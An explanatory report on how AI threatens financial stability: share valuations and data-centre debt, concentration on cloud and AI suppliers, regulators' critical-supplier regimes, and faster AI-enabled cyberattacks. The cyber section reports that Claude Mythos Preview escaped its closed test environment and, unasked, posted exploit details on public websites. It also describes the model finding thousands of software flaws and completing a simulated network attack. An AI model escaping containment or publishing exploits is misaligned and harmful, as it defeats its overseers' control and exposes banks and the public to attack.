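Breeden sounded less confident by the end of June. In her Sintra speech, she said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically approve everything agents do. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) went further in November, stating that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

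The existing rules are probably adequate for a single bank's lending model if supervisors enforce them. An independent reviewer who asks for results from a past recession can find the main weakness in the example above. The larger gap is in detecting errors that firms share, and supervisors could start to close it without new legislation. They could give every large lender the same 1,000 fictional borrowers and the same recession, then compare the predicted defaults with those in real downturns. If the banks all made similar errors, the supervisor would know before the loans went bad, without having to inspect the models.

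## How is this risk connected with a possible fall in AI company shares?

The risk in Adrian's July post is that financial firms use AI in ways that spread trouble. News reports often merge this with the risk that investors lose a lot of money on AI companies. Either could happen without the other. A pension fund that uses no AI can lose money on chipmakers' shares, and a bank that owns no AI shares can make bad loans because its AI credit model is wrong. But the risks are connected, because a crash in AI shares would be the first large test of AI-driven trading, and some of the companies in trouble would be suppliers to banks.

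### How expensive AI shares are

Adrian began his Sintra speech with share prices. Early in 2026, S&P 500 valuations were higher than they had been about 95% of the time in the past. By the end of June, that figure was closer to 80%. Prices had adjusted somewhat, and earnings had kept beating expectations.

Shares can become cheaper relative to earnings even while their prices go up, if earnings grow faster. For example, a share that costs $100 and earns $4 a year trades at 25 times earnings. If earnings rise to $5 and the price to $110, the ratio drops to 22.

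Adrian had another reason for not yet seeing a classic bubble. In a bubble, he would expect prices to rise indiscriminately across the sector, but investors were still paying high prices for some chipmakers while selling shares in software companies whose products AI might replace. This selectivity supports his view, but it doesn't show that the chipmakers are worth what investors paid for them.

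Adrian's main question is whether AI companies' profits will last. He said that open-source models limit what the companies can charge and that competition between the leading developers may erode their profits.

A disappointment would matter more now than a few years ago. AI firms' share of US stock market value rose from 24% in 2022 to 40% in 2025, according to *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a BIS bulletin published five days after Adrian's post. With AI firms at 40% of the market, a 30% fall in their share prices would lower the whole market by 12%, even if all other share prices stayed the same.

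### The case that earnings justify the prices

The optimists have good evidence. The S&P 500's price relative to forecast earnings fell over the year to November because the forecasts rose, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve's latest stability report. The ratio was still above its historical median. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, more than double that of a year earlier. Croucher (2026) points out in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that even the ECB accepts that earnings at the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, have broadly kept pace with expectations.

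AI could also make the whole economy more productive. The median estimate that Aldasoro and colleagues cite is about half a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year, or roughly 5% after a decade. But AI companies might not keep much of that gain, because competition could force them to pass most of it on to their customers.

Current earnings are weaker evidence of what a company's shares are worth for AI companies than for, say, a supermarket chain. Nvidia's revenue comes largely from other companies' spending on AI, so if they cut back, the earnings that make its shares look reasonably priced would fall. Some profits also depend directly on the value of AI companies. Alphabet and Amazon have reported income from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

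The economist Dean Baker thinks there is an AI bubble and that it has started to deflate. In *The AI Bubble* (2026), he argues that the sooner it bursts the better, because a bigger bubble will do more damage.

Lenders could lose money even if Baker's view of AI shares is wrong. In the late 1990s, telecom companies built networks much faster than demand grew. Demand eventually caught up, but many of the companies had gone bankrupt by then. The ECB warns that AI could similarly transform the economy and still leave creditors with losses.

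### Borrowed money and circular deals

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres mostly from their profits. Croucher, citing the ECB's analysis, reports that most American hyperscalers spent more in 2026 than their operations brought in. Adrian said that the largest technology firms finance about half of their AI infrastructure in credit markets. The hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years, according to Georgieva.

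The Federal Reserve's figure is much higher, at about 31% in 2026. It measures borrowing for advanced computing as a share of investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies, so it excludes bank bonds. It also probably counts more AI borrowers than Georgieva's figure does.

Much of the commitment doesn't appear as debt. A hyperscaler may agree to rent a data centre that another company will build, and the builder then borrows against the promised rent. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a liability until the building is in use. Meta used a related method for its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl owned 80% of the joint venture behind it, which kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet, as Lichtenberg explains. The ECB expects that if earnings disappoint, the debt for the AI build-out will gradually move onto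 companies' balance sheets and worsen their credit ratings.

The table compares the main estimates. They overlap, so they can't be added together.

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Who made or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds that AI firms issued in 2025 | $243 billion, up from $79 billion in 2023 | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| Private credit loans to AI-related firms in 2025 | $200 billion, or 8% of all private credit loans | Aldasoro and colleagues |
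| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | Over $680 billion, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 | Federal Reserve |
| Outstanding public debt for advanced computing, October 2026 | Over $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Off-balance-sheet commitments of seven technology companies | Over $3 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Off-balance-sheet commitments of eight technology companies, mid-2026 | Over $4 trillion | ECB |

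Circular financing makes it harder to tell how much real demand there is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although the developer's customers may not have paid for anything yet. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and the developer's future orders.

The IMF reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue, according to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), an IMF summary of the October stability report. Even if the companies that received the $950 billion spent all of it on the promised purchases, they would need another $450 billion, and they would also have to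 repay the $650 billion of debt. The total, about $1.1 trillion plus interest, would have to come from customers or new investors. This is a rough estimate, because the borrowers may not always be the companies that promised the purchases.

Chips can also become obsolete before the companies have paid off the debt used to buy them. Suppose a company sells a ten-year, $10 billion bond at 6% interest to buy chips that are useful for five years. Repaying the bond with interest costs $16 billion. If the chips earn $4 billion a year after running costs, they bring in $20 billion over the five years, which is enough to repay it. If they earn $2 billion a year, they bring in only $10 billion, and the company still owes money on equipment that is worth very little.

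Chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that buyers have used as security for loans. This protects lenders, but a slump in demand would probably lower the price of used chips, and the chipmaker would then have to pay more on its guarantees just as its sales of new chips were falling.

### How a fall could reach banks, insurers and pension funds

The IMF's October report, as Vamvakidis and Wu summarise it, describes several ways in which losses could spread. Combined with the findings of other authorities, they suggest a sequence like this:

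1. A large AI company reports disappointing revenue, and investors sell its shares and those of its partners in circular deals.
2. Investors who bought with borrowed money have to sell other assets as well. The Federal Reserve found hedge funds' borrowing at its highest since its data began in 2013, and concentrated in a small number of funds.
3. Lenders charge AI companies more or refuse to renew their loans. The companies cancel data centres, which cuts the revenue of chipmakers and builders.
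4. Pension funds and insurers lose money on shares, bonds and private loans. Many now rely on the same asset managers and hold more derivatives and assets that are hard to sell. If they have to find cash for margin calls, they may all sell their most tradable assets at the same time.
5. Companies worried about their funding draw on credit lines that private lending funds have promised them. The funds run short of cash and lend less to everyone else.
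6. Banks lose money on loans to AI companies and to the funds that lent to them. They may cut lending in turn, and households that feel poorer spend less, so defaults rise in businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit vehicles and utilities involved in this financing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). They would lose far less than that, because many of these borrowers have other sources of income. A 5% loss would be about $50 billion. In Europe, indirect exposure may matter more. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić warned that banks could be hurt through their links with nonbanks even if their own exposure to AI assets is not material.

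The IMF also ran a stress test of the world's banks. In its adverse scenario, the capital ratios of banks with 22% of global banking assets fall below regulatory limits, up from 18% a year earlier. Because the scenario is general and doesn't test a fall in AI shares alone, the 22% is not an estimate of the effect of an AI crash, and the rise from 18% can't be attributed to AI. A bank below its limit isn't necessarily bankrupt, but it will probably have to lend less or raise money from shareholders. The result is useful mainly as a measure of how many banks would be weak if an AI slump coincided with other trouble.

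The IMF has become more concerned during 2026. In April, it wrote that the effect of slower AI investment on financial stability "appears modest currently". In October, it made a fall in AI-related assets one of its three main risks. It now wants authorities to limit borrowing in AI and private credit, including through capital requirements and caps on bank lending to these sectors. Georgieva also wants more kinds of investors to help finance AI. Each investor would then bear a smaller share of any losses, but more people would be exposed, some of whom may understand the risks less well than today's lenders.

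### The sell-off of November 2026

Part of the fall has already happened. After American voters backed limits on data centres in early November, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index entered a correction (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 6 November 2026). A correction is usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak.

Two weeks later the Nasdaq fell 10% in its worst week since 2020, and its companies lost over $4 trillion in value. Nvidia dropped 23% after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal. Croucher also blames high interest rates and Anthropic's stock market debut, which tested how much investors would pay for AI companies. Shares jumped when Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, but AI companies led the market down again the next day, according to *Wall Street's sugar high quickly disappears* (Associated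 Press, 2026). They were still falling on 25 November despite signs of a strong economy, as Bomey (2026) reported in *The economy is hot, but stocks are not*.

The ECB sees parallels with both the dotcom and subprime bubbles. When dotcom shares collapsed after 2000, shareholders bore most of the losses and the banking system held up. Losses on American subprime mortgages were smaller, but they led to the 2008 crisis because banks and funds had financed the mortgages with a lot of short-term debt. The November sell-off looks more like the dotcom case so far. Croucher described a credit problem only as a possibility, but the ECB had already found that investors were demanding more interest on hyperscalers' bonds.

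### Where the two risks meet

A crash in AI shares would test AI-driven trading because so many programs would be reacting to news about the same few companies. Circular deals link these companies, so a report that one AI developer has missed its revenue target is also bad news for the chipmaker that invested in it and the cloud company that rents it computers. A program that follows those links would sell shares in all three. Language models often trade alike in experiments, but nobody has yet shown that this worsened a fall in a real market.

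Croucher's explanation of the November sell-off doesn't involve trading programs, but they could have deepened it without causing it. Account-level trading records could help show whether they did. Even if they didn't, that would be little evidence about a crash that lasts minutes, because in November people had days to step in and buy.

The second connection is through suppliers. A bank might use an AI developer's model to check payments for fraud and also lend to the company that builds the developer's data centres. If the developer ran out of money, the bank could lose money on the loan and have to replace its fraud checks at the same time. A sudden shutdown is not the most likely outcome, since a buyer or administrator would have good reason to keep serving paying customers. The hyperscalers are also less likely to fail than young AI developers, because they have other large businesses.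 But a struggling supplier could raise its prices or spend less on security well before it went bankrupt, and a bank that depends on it might have few alternatives.

Measures that reduce one of these risks do little to reduce the other. For example, limits on loans to AI companies wouldn't stop trading programs from selling at the same time, and a fully explainable credit model wouldn't protect a bank from a collapse in data-centre bonds. Supervisors could easily check where the two risks overlap by asking each bank to compare its list of AI suppliers with its list of borrowers and investments. Stress tests could then combine a fall in AI shares with the loss of a supplier that appears on both lists.

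## What happens if many institutions depend on the same AI or cloud provider?

If many institutions share a provider and it breaks down, they can all lose the same service on the same day. Each may have had good reasons for choosing that provider, but none can tell from its own contracts how many others did the same. The big outages of recent years came mostly from ordinary faults in payment systems, software and clouds, not from AI. But AI adds another set of suppliers, and by early December 2026 neither the EU nor the UK had put a specialist AI developer under direct financial oversight.

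### The layers beneath a bank's AI

A bank that uses a language model to check payments for fraud probably buys the service from a software company, which sends each query to a model that another company developed. The model runs in a cloud company's data centre, on chips from another supplier, and needs data on customers, merchants and known fraudsters. The bank may have a contract only with the software company.

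The table shows how concentrated each layer is. The UK shares come from the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, and the figures for chips and the world cloud market are rough industry estimates for 2025.

| Layer | What it does | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Carry out the model's calculations | Nvidia sold more than 80% of AI chips |
| Cloud | Rents out computers and storage | Amazon, Microsoft and Google had over 60% of the world market. The top three made up 73% of the cloud providers that UK financial firms named. |
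| Model | Turns a query into an answer or a score | The top three made up 44% of the model providers that UK firms named |
| Data | Trains the model and informs each decision | The top three made up 33% of the data providers that UK firms named |
| Software | Connects the model to the bank's systems | No comparable figure |

The UK shares are based on how often firms named a supplier, not on how much important work it does for them. They also don't show where different suppliers depend on the same cloud provider or chipmaker. Three banks could use three different models that all run in the same cloud, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips that such models run on.

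Each layer also fails differently. If a chipmaker stopped shipping, banks would notice little at first, because the chips already in data centres would keep running. A cloud outage can stop a service within seconds. A bad model update might leave services running but let fraudulent payments through for days before anyone noticed.

Besides technical failures, Adrian mentions cyberattacks and geopolitical disruption as possible causes. Geopolitical disruption matters especially in Europe, where banks and funds are concentrating their activities with a few American suppliers, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. A single US government decision could therefore affect many of these banks and funds.

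### How one bank's safe choice can endanger the system

Suppose a bank has two AI suppliers, each down on 0.1% of days, and can manage with either one. If their failures are independent, both are down on one day in a million (0.001 × 0.001), or about once every 2,700 years. If both run on the same cloud and fail only when it does, the bank loses both on one day in a thousand, or about once every three years, even though each supplier's own record is the same in both cases.

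Most real cases are somewhere in between. If the shared cloud fails with probability q, and each supplier also fails for reasons of its own with probability f, then:

probability that both fail = q + (1 − q) × f²

If a tenth of each supplier's outages come from the cloud, q is 0.01% and f is about 0.09%. Both suppliers then fail on about one day in 9,900, or once in 27 years. That is about a hundred times as often as the bank would expect if it assumed the outages were independent, even though 90% of each supplier's outages are unrelated to the other's.

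Suppose twenty banks each rely on one supplier, and any given supplier fails on one day in a thousand. If the banks all use different suppliers that fail independently, two or more banks are down together on about one day in 5,300, and all twenty practically never. If they share a supplier, all twenty are down on one day in a thousand. Each bank loses its service equally often either way, so it has little reason of its own to prefer separate suppliers.

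The harm to the system can grow much faster than the number of banks affected. If one bank's fraud checks fail and it stops sending payments, its customers can use a card from another bank, and banks waiting for its money can borrow elsewhere. A bank that expects to receive £10 billion and pay out £10 billion during the day needs little spare cash. But if many banks stop sending payments at once, it may need billions at short notice, when its usual lenders are also short of cash.

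An ECB study of November 2026 found that AI could expose institutions to shared risks even when they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, a cloud outage could stop both credit scoring at a bank and portfolio analysis at a fund.

The calculations assume that every outage lasts a full day and happens at random. Most outages are shorter, so the figures overstate the risk. But a provider may be more likely to fail during a market panic, when all its customers send more queries at once, which would make the figures understate the risk.

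### What past outages did

Five recent disruptions show how a fault in a shared system spreads. Two of them hit central banks' own payment systems, and Adrian and colleagues cite these two as evidence that operational problems can spill into core markets.

| Disruption | Duration | Effect | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England payment system, August 2023 | Several hours | Delayed large payments, including some house purchases | None |
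| CrowdStrike security software, July 2024 | The company withdrew a faulty update within about 80 minutes, but some repairs took days | Crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks | None |
| TARGET, the euro area's payment and settlement services, February 2025 | Most of a working day | Delayed payments between banks and securities trades. Some people got wages, pensions or benefits late. | None |
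| Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025 | About 15 hours | Customers of banks and trading apps, including Lloyds and Coinbase, had trouble using their accounts | None. An automated system mishandled internet addresses. |
| Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic, 18 November 2025 | About three hours at its worst, almost six in all | Disrupted many websites, including ChatGPT and Claude | Indirect. A file for a machine-learning system that detects bots grew too large. |

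The Cloudflare outage began when a database change duplicated entries in a file that a machine-learning model needed. The oversized file crashed the software, so the fault was not in the model itself. Although ChatGPT and Claude come from competing developers, a bank that used one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both, much as in the example with two suppliers.

The TARGET outage shows that having a backup isn't enough. A piece of hardware had failed, but engineers first suspected the database, which delayed the switch to another site. TARGET belongs to the euro area's central banks, so tougher rules for outside suppliers would not have prevented the outage.

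Outside suppliers are a common source of technology failures and cyber incidents. Walker (2026) reported in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that they caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). At euro area banks, about one in five cyber incidents began with a third party, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). The two figures cover different firms and kinds of incident, and neither separates AI suppliers from other suppliers.

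The argument for worrying about AI suppliers in particular therefore relies mainly on an analogy with cloud services and ordinary software. The analogy works well for outages, because a model that runs in a cloud stops when the cloud does. It is less useful for judging how serious the loss would be, which depends on what banks use the model for.

### System-wide mapping and the EU's registers

Adrian's first remedy is to map AI-related dependencies across the whole financial system. The nearest thing to such a map comes from DORA, which since January 2025 has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets collected these registers as the first step in choosing which suppliers to oversee, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party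 providers* (2025).

Contracts alone can make the market look more varied than it is. For example, if thirty banks buy fraud checks from twelve software companies, but nine of those companies send their queries to the same model, most of the banks depend on one developer that doesn't appear in their contracts.

DORA's registers can show part of this chain, because firms also have to list important subcontractors behind their critical services. However, the standard form the EU adopted in 2024 has categories for cloud services, software licences and data analysis, but none for AI. An authority could find an AI developer's name in a register and still not know which model the bank uses or what for. A software company can also switch models in an afternoon, well before the bank next files its register.

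Paperjam reports that the ECB now advises financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers. That would help each firm, but only an authority that combines the maps can see how many firms would fail together. The registers would probably benefit most from adding the name of the underlying model, the cloud it runs on, and how long the bank could manage without it.

### Which suppliers authorities oversee directly

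Under DORA, EU authorities can designate a supplier as critical if its failure could disrupt many financial firms. They consider how important the supplier is to the system, whether it supports essential activities, and how easily firms could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data-centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) also names IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group.

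Anthropic and OpenAI are not among the 19. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if the supplier's failure would threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system, as A&O Shearman's *UK Approach to Critical Third-Party Supplier Designation Published* explains. Its first four designations, of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies, took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

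On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock was included for the technology it sells to other financial firms, such as its Aladdin investment platform, not for the money it manages.

None of the nine is a specialist AI developer either. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models, but they are on both lists mainly as cloud companies. British oversight covers only the particular services that matter to the whole system, so it may or may not cover the models the three companies sell through their clouds.

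The Treasury Committee had wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the first four designations but said specific AI firms might need to be designated too.

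Overseeing cloud providers first makes sense, because a large cloud outage would probably stop many AI services too. But it doesn't address the risk of a faulty model update, which can reach every customer while the cloud is working normally. The UK's record on cloud companies is another reason not to wait too long to oversee AI developers. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring reliance on cloud companies in 2018 and warned in 2021 that this reliance could threaten stability without more direct oversight. The first designations came five years after that warning. Designating AI developers should take less time now that the law exists, and the second group of British designations followed four months after the first.

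### Minimum resilience standards

Adrian also wants minimum resilience standards for key providers. The British regime comes closer to this than DORA because it puts duties on the providers themselves. Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026) cites two sets of rules, one from the Prudential Regulation Authority and one from the FCA. Among other things, a designated provider must identify the people, technology and subcontractors behind each important service, decide how much disruption is tolerable, test the service against severe scenarios and report serious incidents.

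DORA puts most of its detailed duties on financial firms. For each critical supplier, a lead overseer from one of the three EU authorities can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. The supplier doesn't have to follow the recommendations, but as a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using it. Suppliers that refuse to cooperate, for example by withholding information, can be fined up to 1% of their average daily worldwide sales for each day they refuse, for up to six months. A supplier with yearly sales of €100 billion could be fined up to €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months.

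An order to stop using a major cloud could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so neither the supplier nor the banks would find the threat very believable. In *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) also reported doubts about how far EU authorities can control American cloud companies. The overseers probably get more practical power from inspections and from the suppliers' wish to keep their financial customers.

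Both regimes can miss companies further down the supply chain. Global outages, including one on the day the EU published its list, showed how much depends on suppliers not on the list, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025). The law firm suggests overseers could reach some of these companies by examining how designated suppliers choose their subcontractors. The EU authorities are also due to update the list every year.

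In both regimes, financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers. This makes sense for a single contract, since the bank knows best what it needs. It works less well for risks that come from other banks' choices, because no contract can fix those risks.

### Plans for outages that hit many firms

The third remedy is planning for correlated outages, which hit many firms together. Paperjam reports that the ECB recommends fallbacks across several providers and regions. Form3, for example, runs its payment technology on several clouds at once, so one can fail without stopping the service.

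Switching between AI models is harder than switching between clouds, because two models rarely give the same answers. One fraud model might flag 1% of payments and its replacement 3%. A bank that handles a million payments a day would have 30,000 to review instead of 10,000, with the same staff. The bank has to test the second model beforehand and decide which checks it can relax. A simpler fallback, such as an old set of hand-written fraud rules that runs on the bank's own computers, may be safer.

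Banks' individual backup plans can also clash. If the largest cloud fails and every bank moves its work to the second largest, the second may run out of capacity. Authorities could check for this with a system-wide scenario, such as two days without the largest cloud, and add up the capacity banks would request from each remaining supplier. They could then repeat the exercise with a popular AI model that keeps running but gives wrong answers. This second test matters because a bank may not realise that it should switch. It would also help prepare for an attack on shared software, which could at first look like an ordinary fault.

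### How official approval could increase concentration

Adrian warned against favouring a few approved AI providers. A bank's risk manager has a reason to choose from an official list even when a better supplier isn't on it, because a listed supplier is easier to defend if something goes wrong. If most managers do this, a list meant to reduce risk makes the whole system depend on fewer companies.

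The EU and UK lists name the suppliers whose failure would do the most damage, and inclusion is not meant as approval. But customers could easily mistake close supervision for a mark of quality. Business Quarter reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. A company might well want the reputation that comes with it. The British rules forbid designated providers from implying that regulators endorse them.

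Costs could have a similar effect. Tests, reports and inspections cost a large provider less per customer than a small one, so heavy standards could drive smaller rivals out of finance. Designation may also make people expect the government to rescue a provider in trouble. Leitner, Singh and colleagues warned in *The rise of artificial intelligence* (2024) that concentrated AI suppliers could become too big to fail. There is no good evidence so far that either list has changed what banks buy. Most of the listed suppliers were already dominant, and the British list is less than five months old.

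Well-known suppliers usually have more engineers, better security and a longer record for banks to check. Suppose the best-known supplier fails on one day in 2,000, and each of four smaller, independent suppliers fails on one day in 1,000. If twenty banks all choose the best-known supplier, each loses service half as often as it would with a smaller one, but all twenty lose it together about once every five and a half years. If the banks divide evenly among the four smaller suppliers, five lose service together about every eight months, but ten or more do so only about once in 450 years.

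Variety is the better choice if customers and other banks can cope fairly easily when five of the twenty banks are down. It is the worse choice if the smaller suppliers are much less secure, or if all four suppliers run on the same cloud. In that case the banks would have accepted more frequent failures for little protection.

Authorities can reduce the risk without forcing banks to use different suppliers. A supervisor with a good map of which banks rely on which suppliers could let many banks use the best-known one, and require a tested, independent backup from the banks whose failure would hurt others most. It could also set standards that any supplier can meet, instead of publishing a short list of approved ones. That would give smaller suppliers a way into the market and banks one less reason to choose the same supplier as each other.

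## How does AI change the danger of a cyberattack on the financial system?

AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster and lets one attacker reach many firms at once. This is the central argument of the June 2026 staff note by Adrian and colleagues. Their main concern, ahead of new kinds of attack, is that attackers will find flaws in software that much of the financial system shares and exploit them before firms can fix them.

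### Why speed turns one flaw into many break-ins

Banks run many of the same operating systems, cloud services and free software components. When someone reports a flaw in one of these, the maker releases a fix, called a patch, which each bank has to test and install. Attackers can study the flaw in the meantime.

Suppose 100 banks use the same program, and half of those still exposed install the patch every ten days. If attackers need 60 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, only one or two banks are still exposed by then. If they need five days, about 71 are. More generally, if the number of exposed banks halves every h days and attackers need t days:

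share of banks still exposed = (½)^(t/h)

The attack is the same in both cases, but the faster version could hit most of the banking system.

AI could also let attackers target more banks at once. A group with ten skilled members may be able to break into only two or three banks at a time, whereas software that carries out most of the steps itself could try all 71 in the same week. Adrian and colleagues add that AI can find flaws in old or specialised programs written in languages that few human attackers know. Banks still rely on many such programs.

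In May, the IMF said attackers were being held back because the most capable models were not yet widely available and because closed software made for finance was harder to attack than open-source software. It expected both protections to weaken quickly.

### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

In more than 70% of the cases reported in 2026 up to October, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers used it, according to Vamvakidis and Wu. In 2021, the share was less than half as large, and makers typically had close to 300 days. Adrian and colleagues show a similar trend in a chart from Zerodayclock.com, which measures the time between a flaw's public disclosure and the first confirmed attack using it.

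These figures cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, which are a small minority of all flaws. They may also exaggerate the trend if they group flaws by the year of disclosure. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 100 of the flaws disclosed in each year, 35 of them immediately and 65 over the next few years. A count made before the year is over might include the 35 fast cases but only 15 of the slow ones, which would put the immediate share at 70% instead of 35%. The figures also don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

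Some of the note's most striking numbers come from CrowdStrike, a security vendor with a commercial interest in customers taking threats seriously. It reported that activity by attackers using AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. That figure depends on how well the company can recognise when an attack uses AI, which is often difficult to tell from the outside.

CrowdStrike also found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another, about 40% less than the 48 minutes they took in 2024. Adrian and colleagues describe this as a 65% reduction, but 65% is the increase in speed. Even a 40% reduction matters to a bank whose security staff need an hour to investigate an alarm.

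### Why Claude Mythos Preview alarmed finance ministries

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it withheld from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. In the company's tests, the model found thousands of serious, previously unreported flaws, which affected every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network without human help. However, a simulation can't fully show how such an attack would fare against a bank's security team.

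The early results alarmed governments and regulators, according to City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*. In May, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of an "all-government" effort that would include the private sector, according to The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026).

Finance ministries had good reason to take an interest in Mythos, because nearly every bank uses the kinds of software in which it found flaws. The IMF noted that even people without expert skills could use the model to find and exploit such flaws. Anthropic had not specifically trained it to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers' models were likely to gain it too. OpenAI soon announced models with broadly similar abilities.

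Anthropic gave a small group of invited organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, which started with 12 partners, $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) explains that the purpose was to let defenders prepare before any wider commercial release. The invited firms were American, but a bank in Madrid could still benefit if one of them fixed a flaw in software that the bank also used.

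However, a bank outside the programme couldn't use Mythos to check its own systems, and would still have to install every patch. The head start could also be short. Banco de España expected several tools with advanced capabilities to appear, and the IMF doubted that temporary restrictions could replace lasting defences. Restricting who can use a model also does not help much if the model spreads what it finds. During one controlled test, Mythos got out of its closed test environment and, without being asked, published details of an exploit on public websites.

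### How an outage becomes a financial crisis

A cyberattack can start a financial crisis even if the attackers steal no money. If a bank can't send payments, as in any payment outage, the banks waiting for them may run short of cash. If those banks also keep paying the disabled bank as usual, say $20 billion a day, that money is stuck there by the evening.

A software error caused a similar problem at the Bank of New York in November 1985. The bank kept receiving and paying for government bonds but couldn't deliver them to buyers and collect the money, so the Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight. A deliberate attack could cause the same shortage of cash.

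The next problem is missed margin calls. A hedge fund might owe a clearing house $50 million by the next morning and have $500 million at the disabled bank, which can't send the payment. If the clearing house waits, it risks a loss if the fund turns out to be in real financial trouble. If it declares a default and sells the fund's positions, it may push prices down for everyone who holds the same assets.

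When a bank reopens after a cyberattack, customers may withdraw their money because they fear another one. A bank with $100 billion of deposits and $12 billion of cash and easily sold assets can cover withdrawals of 10% of its deposits. If customers withdraw 15%, it has to borrow or sell loans and bonds it meant to keep. If several banks sell at once, they can push prices down and turn a temporary shortage of cash into a lasting loss.

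AI could also speed up withdrawals by making false rumours more convincing. A fake video of the bank's chief executive admitting to huge losses would be easier to believe while the bank's app was down. Adrian and colleagues warn that such disinformation could increase price swings and lead more investors to copy one another in markets already under stress.

A central bank can often break this chain by lending cash to a sound bank until its systems recover. Lending is harder if attackers have altered the records of who owns what, because neither the bank nor the central bank can be sure what the bank is worth or what it can offer as security. A short attack that corrupts data could therefore be worse than a longer one that only shuts systems down.

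No cyberattack has yet caused a full financial crisis. Past outages mostly affected one system or supplier, and authorities had time to respond. AI makes a crisis more likely if it lets attackers disable several large banks on the same day.

### The seven actions in the June note

Banks already have strong reasons to protect themselves, but an attack on one bank also harms others. Suppose it costs a bank $50 million to separate its internal systems so that an intruder can't move easily between them. If this saves the bank $30 million in expected losses and saves other firms $100 million, the system as a whole gains, but the bank loses $20 million by doing it. Adrian and colleagues use this difference between private and public benefits to justify government action. They ask national authorities to do seven things:

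1. **Update monitoring of cyber risk.** Include AI-enabled attacks that hit many firms through the same software or supplier, and track when new AI abilities shorten the time available to respond.
2. **Strengthen oversight of outside AI suppliers.** Find out which firms depend on them, including through AI built into other products, and how firms would cope without them.
3. **Coordinate with other sectors.** Agree who does what if trouble spreads between finance, energy, telecoms and transport.
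4. **Expand cyber exercises.** Test both the recovery of computer systems and the effects on capital, cash and markets.
5. **Set standards for disclosure.** Require firms to report serious incidents promptly, in a consistent form, and to say which services and suppliers they affect.
6. **Coordinate internationally on AI governance.** Promote comparable safety tests and basic safeguards across countries.
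7. **Build the capacity to monitor frontier AI.** Give supervisors enough money and technical staff, and check that financial firms do the same.

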